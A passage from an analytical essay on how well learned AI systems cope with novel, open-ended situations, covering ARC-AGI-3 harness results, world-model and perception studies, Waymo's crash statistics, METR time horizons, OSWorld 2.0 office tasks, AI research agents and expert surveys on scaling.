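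When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show a larger effect. Each row below is a setting for how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
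|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with its memory intact and no private reasoning than with the maximum amount of private reasoning in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it scored lower with a little private reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

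The Decoder reports that ARC Prize told OpenAI a standard set-up without any company's special settings makes the comparison fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated type of interface. ARC Prize is right that comparing models requires a common interface, but OpenAI also has a point, because the Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, a handicap the human testers didn't have. The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, so its result fairly measures what Astra can do when used as its developer intends.

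Some reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. That is still eight times the score of OpenAI's previous model in the same harness.

The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. But at the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people.

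### The shorthand in Astra's notes

ARC Prize's account of how Astra plays focuses on the notes Astra carries forward. In a game called s5i5, coloured parts grow, shrink and rotate when the player clicks controls. Astra wrote down the length of each part, the coordinates of the control that changed it, and plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic world model.

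Such notes reduce 4,096 cells to a few numbers that determine what happens next. Engineers didn't choose those numbers, and if the game was new to the model, it can't have learned them from training on that game. This is the clearest example so far of a system passing something like the relevance test, because it found out during play which parts of the input mattered.

The notes don't prove that Astra reasons in this form, since a model can make a decision one way and explain it another. But the Standard harness deletes the rest of Astra's reasoning, so in long games Astra probably relies heavily on the notes. The notes must have limits, though, because Astra did far better when it could also keep its private reasoning.

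When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it built its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the board. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as tests of the model and its tools together.

### Is seeing the board the hard part?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that models fail at these games mainly because they perceive the board poorly. A model that receives the board as a long list of numbers has to infer which cells are adjacent before it can reason about the game.

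In Banwait's main demonstration, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20. When given the grid as numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves and never reached the goal. When given a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. It needed 12 with both a picture and a description of the scene, and six when it could also write code. A person needs about ten. These differences are large, but he ran each version only once, on one level.

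He then built a "perception engine", a program with no learned parts that analyses each board before a language model receives it. The engine lists objects and tracks their movement. It also computes facts such as whether the player can reach an object, or whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. It keeps these facts separate from guesses about what things are for, and attaches a quick test to each guess. For instance, it may mark a blue and orange square as possibly the player, and the test is to press an arrow key and see if the square moves.

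The results supported Banwait's decision to separate an object's shape and position from its purpose. On 23 games not used to design it, the engine rebuilt every grid perfectly, but it identified the player in only 6 of 14 games and found working buttons in 7 of 29 tries. Methods for describing shape and position carry over to a new game, but an object's purpose depends on the game and has to be discovered by experiment. Similarly, a delivery robot's camera can show that there is a box by the door, but not whether the household wants parcels left in it.

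The evidence that perception is the main limit is weaker. Banwait's agent scored 59.4% on the public games without the engine's descriptions and 63.5% with them. On the hidden games of a Kaggle competition, its score rose from 10.98 to 16.53 with the full engine, but that version also handled memory differently. Banwait attributes 72% of the points lost in the first public run to levels the agent never finished because of misperception. But his example is an agent that wrongly declared a level impossible after 739 actions, which looks more like a mistaken theory than misperception.

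*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that perception isn't what limits leading models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. The paper infers that the model could read the boards but lacked a strategy. However, the Duke harness lets the model analyse past boards with code, which may also help it read them, so the comparison doesn't fully separate poor perception from the lack of a strategy.

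OpenAI's experiment better separates perception from memory. It nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's public score by improving the model's memory while still supplying the boards as text. In the recordings, Opus 4.7 also noticed effects correctly but failed to combine them. Perception probably holds back smaller models like the one Banwait used, and clearer input helps any model, but the strongest models seem to have had more trouble remembering and building on what they saw.

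### Writing a simulator and then searching it

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, have a language model write the simulator that a search needs. Their harness, also called Schema, uses *program induction*, which means finding a program that reproduces a set of examples. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It writes a program that predicts the next board from the present one and an action.
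2. The harness replays every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction, so that the agent can correct the program.
3. The agent picks a goal and searches for a way to reach it inside the program, which uses up no moves in the game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first surprise.

Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games using Claude Fable 5. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness that also let it keep notes and run programs. Zeng and colleagues ran these tests themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the scores.

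Their more informative experiment removed one part of Schema at a time. They ran it with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves to check the program | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping at the first surprise | 52.4% |

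Removing the stop at the first wrong prediction hurt performance the most. On the second level of ls20, the agent without this stop assumed it could use a refuelling station twice. It made another 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. The study's most useful lesson for open environments may be that an agent with an incomplete model can still do well if it promptly notices when the model is wrong.

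Search also mattered. On the fifth level of ls20, an agent whose program had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves took 233 actions when it had to plan by hand and 65 when it could search. Brute-force search was hopeless on the raw game but became useful once the agent had reduced the game to a short program. Learning made search possible here instead of replacing it, which is closer to how MuZero works than to how the chess transformers work.

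### How many examples a new rule takes

Schema relies on a language model's extensive prior knowledge of games and programming. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) studies a much smaller network, with 35 million parameters, that has to learn new rules by adjusting its own weights. It trains first on recordings of people playing other games, then keeps training after every move of a new game.

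The researchers identified 69 recurring rules in 20 games, such as a tile that rotates a symbol or a block that slides when the player pushes it. They counted each time a rule took effect as one *exposure*. They scored the network only on the cells that the rule changed, because a network that copied the previous board would get 98.8% of all cells right.

The network reached a lasting accuracy of at least 80% on four-fifths of the rules, and on half within about 80 exposures. When it couldn't update its weights, it reached that level on only one rule in seven. Eighty exposures is far fewer than the millions of steps world models normally need. The learning is still slow by human standards, since a person finishes the whole first level of ls20 in about ten actions.

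Training on more games beforehand steadily reduced the network's errors, but using more than two recordings of the same game helped little. Variety also mattered more than quantity for chess positions, taxi routes and robot demonstrations.

The network learned more than a list of past moves. After 10 to 19 exposures to a rule about a key, it predicted the key's effect in new places with about 80% accuracy. But it also overgeneralised. After learning how an object moved, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it reached. The network without updates made this mistake less often because it had hardly learned that the object moved.

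To test whether better predictions lead to better play, the researchers attached the network to a simplified version of Rudakov and colleagues' explorer, which then chose the actions whose predicted results looked most novel. The scores are out of 100 and cover the first 1,000 actions in each public game.

| Explorer | Score |
|---|---|
| No world model | 0.15 |
| World model without updates | 0.18 |
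| World model that keeps learning | 0.46 |
| Perfect predictions | 1.39 |

Even the explorer in the last row, which had exact predictions of what its next moves would do, scored only 1.39 because it searched for new states without any information about the goal. A good world model lets an agent plan, but the agent also has to guess the goal. Onoda and colleagues did not study goals. Much of language models' advantage may come from training on text about thousands of games and what usually counts as winning them.

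### Public games, hidden games and practice

Scores on the public games warrant more caution than scores on the hidden ones because anyone can study the public games while building an agent. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. The public games are also easier. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists public-game scores that developers report themselves and the foundation doesn't normally check, including 63.1% and 20.5% for two systems that learn as they play.

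| System | Games | Who ran or hosted the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | semi-private | ARC Prize | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | semi-private | ARC Prize | 62.7% |
| Banwait's agent | hidden competition set | Kaggle | 16.53 |
| Onoda and colleagues' agent | hidden competition set | Kaggle | 0.20 |
| Schema with Claude Fable 5 | public | Zeng and colleagues | 99.2% |
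| Banwait's agent | public | Banwait | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning | public | OpenAI | 38.3% |

Banwait's agent lost about three-quarters of its score when it moved from public to hidden games. Some of the drop may come from harder games and from the competition's limits (one graphics processor, nine hours for the whole set and no internet). Its score of 16.53 under those limits is still far above the first milestone winner's 1.21. ARC Prize (2026) describes that winner as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Banwait's model was considerably larger, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to his other design choices.

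Developers can't prepare for particular games that are kept hidden, but they could still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grids. *ARC-AGI-3* reports as evidence that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The designers made the new benchmark's private games different in kind from the public ones, which makes such training less effective but can't prevent it.

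If Astra had practised on many similar games, its score would mainly show that its training covered one genre well. ARC Prize published nothing that shows whether it had. The best check is to test it on a different genre. DiG-bench is a set of text games in which the player sees short strings of letters and symbols and must discover hidden rules with only a few lives. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra at maximum effort won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. In a third test, MazeBench, Astra with Schema matched the median of the top 50 human players. Its ability to discover rules therefore isn't limited to coloured grids, though all three tests are games with fixed rules.

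Astra's eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with gains of similar size on other tests, where its results were mixed. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index of AI abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same score as the model it replaced. It improved on long office tasks but got worse on some others, including customer support for a bank. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may partly mean that the old version no longer separated strong models.

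### A small world that waits

ARC Prize says that Astra's result doesn't make it a general intelligence, and that these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. An action in a given state always has the same result. Nearly everything that matters is visible on the board, and each level has a definite end, which the game signals when the player reaches it. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, even if that takes hours.

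Within those limits, the best systems now start without examples, work out which of thousands of inputs matter, infer a goal, and finish in fewer moves than most people. The chess networks and the taxi model never had to do this. The best learned systems can therefore cope with new rules in environments of this size, although the scores in March seemed to support claims that they couldn't.

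## Evidence from real work: driverless cars and software agents

City traffic, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, keeps moving while a driver decides what to do, and much of what matters in it is out of sight. Driverless taxis operate in these conditions every day, and software agents have started to do office work and research. Their results show how learned systems cope with situations that nobody designed as a test.

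### 271 million miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes with those of human drivers, counting every crash of a given severity, regardless of who was at fault.

The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. It covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since people crash more often in dense parts of a city.

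| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so chance could affect the result a lot. The Poisson method that Waymo uses for crash rates gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which means the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, there were about 182 compared with an expected 1,023, and the interval for the reduction is much narrower, roughly 79% to 85%.

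These intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the baseline. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Waymo's crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as its injury crashes. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the drop in injury crashes probably isn't fully explained by the taxis having no driver, and sometimes no passenger, to injure.

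Waymo's researchers developed the method in a series of peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that paper's main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

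Other measures also favor Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, which have better safety features than average.

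All of these baselines include people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder comparison, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate the same way.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varied less between cities than the human rate did. It ranged from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A system that had learned only the streets of one city would probably have done much worse in the others.

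### How many miles a rare event takes

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet must drive to prove that it is safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would get through n miles without a death with probability

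(1 − p)^n.

We can be 95% confident that the fleet is safer than that once this probability falls to 5%, which happens when n is about 3/p. With p at 1.09 in 100 million, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* puts this at 275 million miles without a death. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Showing that it is only slightly safer than people would take far more driving, and Kalra and Paddock's estimates run to hundreds of billions of miles.

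At the time, this seemed to make it infeasible to prove safety by driving. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would be too few. Waymo has since driven about 200 times the 2016 record, nearly RAND's 275 million miles. It still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

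Waymo could reach firm conclusions about injuries much sooner because injuries are more common and the difference from human drivers is so large. But the total also combines many versions of the software. A strict test would require restarting the count whenever the software changed in a way that might matter, and no version would stay in service long enough to complete the test.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from the record about unusual situations. Suppose an odd arrangement of vehicles turns up once every 10 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times. If they caused an injury in a third of those encounters, an appalling rate, that would add nine crashes to a total of about 182. The average would still look excellent, as it did with the insulin parcels.

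### A pickup truck facing the wrong way

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled the software two months later and explained that its cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because the pickup and the tow truck were pointing in different directions. Predicting that a vehicle will go roughly where it points is nearly always right, but here the relevant fact was that the pickup was attached to the tow truck. A person would probably have noticed this at once, even without having seen a truck towed that way before.

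The second collision shows a disadvantage of running one policy in every car. If one car misjudges a strange situation, another with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver may well get it right where the first did not. The advantage is that a repair also reaches every car. Recalling software generally means updating it, and Waymo's engineers had corrected the whole fleet before they announced the recall. This is a good way to run a taxi service, but it isn't open-world adaptation in Holder and colleagues' sense.

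The crash statistics describe that whole service, and the learned driving software is only one part of it. Waymo prepares detailed maps before it opens in a city, so its cars don't have to discover the layout of the streets. It also chooses where to operate. The figures cover surface streets in places with no appreciable snow, and they exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

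The human drivers in the baseline used the same streets in the same climate, so the choice of cities doesn't make the comparison unfair. But the 82% reduction may not hold in other conditions, such as a Minneapolis winter.

Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote worker, who can give a car extra information about an unusual scene. Waymo credits this with helping the service expand safely. An outside audit found that the arrangement follows the industry's best practices and that the cars count as autonomous by the industry's standards. But the relevance test depends on how often a person had to tell a car what was in the scene, and crashes per mile don't measure that.

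### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Driving is naturally measured in miles, while METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software agents by the length of task they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid skilled people to do software and research tasks, timed their work, and then had AI agents try the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people, though the agent itself may finish sooner.

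METR fits a curve in which each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by a constant factor, about 1.8 on average. On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 23% of four-hour tasks and 80% of 12-minute tasks. If the curve held that far, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and almost error-free marking. But for most practical uses, horizons at high reliability matter more than the 50% horizon, at which an agent fails half its tasks.

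GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. Some property other than length evidently determines whether it can do a task.

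Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) later enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where its limit lies. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which means the suite can no longer reliably measure the strongest models.

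Even below that limit, the estimates are rough. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

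### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a computer can usually score the results. Ordinary jobs are seldom like this. To find out how much this difference matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make a task messy. These include an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes it can't undo, the need to seek out information, and success criteria that aren't fully stated. Several of these properties make an environment open.

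Two contractors and a researcher recorded which properties each task had, and the number of properties was the task's messiness score, from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length would predict. If that trend continued, a task scoring 9 would have a success rate nearly 50 percentage points lower than an average task of the same length. But this estimate goes beyond the data, and messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also picked properties they expected to trouble current models, which probably exaggerates the effect.

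The trend over time was much more encouraging. On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. Progress on the messier half showed no sign of slowing. This is fairly good evidence that whatever improved the models also helped with some of the difficulties of open environments, though METR's tasks contain only mild forms of them.

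One small experiment suggests that what makes a task messy for people can be quite different from what makes it messy for AI. The task was to find a fact in a file somewhere in a set of folders, and the instructions called the file "the AR report". OpenAI's o1 model succeeded in 34% of attempts. The researchers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped mentioning the report in the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed, whereas it looked more widely when it had no name to search for.

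### Coding, clicking and driving

A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance system.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
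| Using a computer by looking and clicking | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | measured differently | about 20 months |

A tenfold improvement takes just over a year if performance doubles every four months, but five and a half years at Tesla's rate. METR suggests that all benchmarks are probably easier than the corresponding real work, because developers can run and score them cheaply and so can train on similar tasks. Progress in driving may look slow partly because driving was the only entry that didn't come from a benchmark.

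Horizons can be even shorter for physical tasks. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could handle long programming tasks, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

Computer use then improved much as METR's trend implied. People take a median of about 112 seconds per task in OSWorld, a collection of short desktop tasks, and succeed about 73% of the time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, once reported a best AI score of a little over 40%. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the test.

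### Half the marks, a fifth of the tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces those short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must follow a guide to the company's rules, match emailed receipts to charges on a bank statement, and find the employee's details in a previous claim. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should include. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

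An average task has about 27 checkpoints. The *partial score* gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while *full completion* requires passing all of them. Even an agent that passed each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of such tasks (0.95^27).

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
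| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | about $7 |

For most office work, full completion is a more useful figure than partial completion, since an expense claim with the wrong total is of little use. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that analysis completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

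The agents could mostly click the right buttons and write working code. They did worst when a task depended on something the instructions didn't state, when they had to keep track of many items, when sources conflicted, or when the situation changed. They tended to guess instead of asking the user, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

In one audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left. It didn't take this into account in its next step and filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio.

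These results are from June, before the release of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both did far better than their predecessors on ARC-AGI-3, so newer models may well have improved here too. Later results may not be directly comparable, because some cover only part of the collection. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks.

### Sound engineering, rejected papers

Research is even more open-ended, because researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model's data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing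 credit, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

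The agents began with good ideas, similar to the ones the human researchers started with. They tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results, and abandoned them. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. When it finished, it had used little more than a third of its budget for running the model.

This resembles a search that permanently deletes a move after one unreliable estimate of its value, which AlphaZero's search does not do. A research project also has no clear win or loss to correct such estimates. Other researchers have reported agents beating human experts on tasks where a program can score each attempt, such as making a small model train faster.

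The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have run a better experiment. They evidently could not tell which criticisms in a long list mattered most, which is a new form of the relevance problem.

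There were only two papers, and the markers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. People also helped the agents by fixing a software bug that the agents couldn't fix, extending the deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable rewrite. The failures don't seem specific to one model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the questions using different software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with stronger models.

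### When people help or choose the work

The main advantage of field evidence is that it can include situations nobody thought of beforehand. An engineer can simulate a pickup truck being towed backwards, but probably only after hearing about one. Field use also shows what a marking scheme leaves out. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does.

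The disadvantage is that nobody controls the conditions. Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 deliveries, of which 100 involve something strange. It calls a person for help with 90 of those, and the person resolves them. It mishandles the other ten. The company can truthfully report a failure rate of 0.1%, but without the helper the rate could be as high as 1%. If the company also avoids streets where strange things often happen, the record will look even better, although the robot is no more capable.

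However, asking for help also takes some ability. The robot in this example recognised 90 of the 100 strange deliveries as strange, which is a large part of handling them. A robot that reliably recognised what it couldn't handle could work safely in places its training didn't cover, if someone answered quickly enough. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often lacked this ability, since they guessed when they should have asked.

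It would help to know how often driverless cars request human help per thousand miles, and how that rate changes after they enter a new city. If requests fell while the crash rate stayed low, and engineers hadn't just added the difficult places to the map, this would be good evidence that the software was learning to handle unfamiliar situations. If the cars kept requesting help as often, a low crash rate would still mean safer streets, but people would be supplying some of the judgement.

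## What researchers say in surveys and arguments

Researchers who look at much the same evidence disagree about whether scaling will be enough. Some object only to language models, some to trained neural networks of any kind, and a few to the idea that any computer program could make open-world decisions. Even if language models fail at these decisions, another learning system might succeed, and a different sort of program might succeed even if every neural network fails.

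### 475 researchers and a question about AGI

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The association brought together 24 experienced researchers, who wrote about 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and surveyed its wider community on the same topics. Of the 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked mainly in companies, and just over half were in North America.

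76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work.

Journalists interpreted that answer differently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treated it as a judgment on scaling up large language models, and The Decoder did much the same. IBM's *Beyond big models*, which includes an interview with the panel's leader, Francesca Rossi, concludes that most respondents think deep learning alone isn't enough. But "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and a respondent could reject scaling while expecting a new kind of neural network to succeed.

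The 76% is probably also based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other agents with bodies. People with strong opinions about AGI may have been the most likely to choose the AGI questions.

The question also did not concern open-world decisions. A robot could deliver parcels to every front door in the country and still not be an AGI, because it couldn't write a legal brief. A program could also match experts at every office job but be unable to deliver a parcel to a door with a wasps' nest beside it.

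AAAI published the survey results in March 2025, a year before ARC-AGI-3 launched. According to Live Science, some respondents pointed to the fact that GPT-5 had not yet been released as a sign of trouble, and OpenAI released it that August. Some respondents may well have changed their minds since.

The answers about reasoning are more relevant to search. Only 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves a search process. But 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. People with that view would naturally doubt that scaling neural networks is enough, so the 76% may partly reflect which methods the respondents favour.

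### A smaller poll from October 2026

The publication Cybernews asked a comparable question in a newer survey of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these researchers, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

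The drop in scepticism from 76% to 52% in eighteen months may not reflect a real change in opinion, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. With 103 respondents, chance alone could also move the result by about ten percentage points. Some of the answers seem inconsistent too. About 23 people said AGI already exists, but only 20 said current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three people who said AGI exists didn't say current methods are enough.

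*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives more general reasons for caution about these surveys. They may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and rewording a question can change the answers substantially. Experts also have no track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how good their judgement is. The surveys do show that doubts about scaling are common among people who know the subject, but whether those doubts are justified depends on the arguments behind them.

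### Search, learning and cheaper computers

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had beaten the alternatives by a large margin, because computation kept getting cheaper. He wrote that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, which helped at first but held them back as computers got faster. He named both search and learning as methods that can keep using more computation, and one of his examples is Deep Blue's search, so the essay doesn't argue for learning over search.

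However, cheaper computation helps learning much more than search, provided someone can find enough data. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in about 20 years. By Shannon's figures, that would let a brute-force chess program look one more pair of moves ahead. With a thousand times as much data, a learning system whose error follows a power law with α = 0.25 would cut its error by a factor of 5.6.

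Sutton's argument predicts that built-in knowledge will matter less as computation grows. A week after his essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people were still building in knowledge, but now by designing networks instead of writing rules. Image-recognition networks, for instance, had been designed to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Monroe and Chalmers's chess transformer supports Brooks, since a design suited to the chessboard improved it slightly more than doubling its size did. But Sutton expected built-in knowledge to help for a while, so a few examples like this don't refute him. Such designs would count against him if they kept their advantage at every scale.

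### The case for continued scaling

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told an audience at Stanford that a generation of researchers had held AI back by being too confident about what scaling couldn't do. He cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture as proof that language models can discover new knowledge, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He also conceded that language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring good judgement. Many open-world decisions require good judgement over a long period.

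Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less certain. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as saying that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He said the missing abilities were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He has since put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Most of the abilities he listed matter at a front door, where a robot that meets its first wasps' nest has to learn from that one example and remember it the next day.

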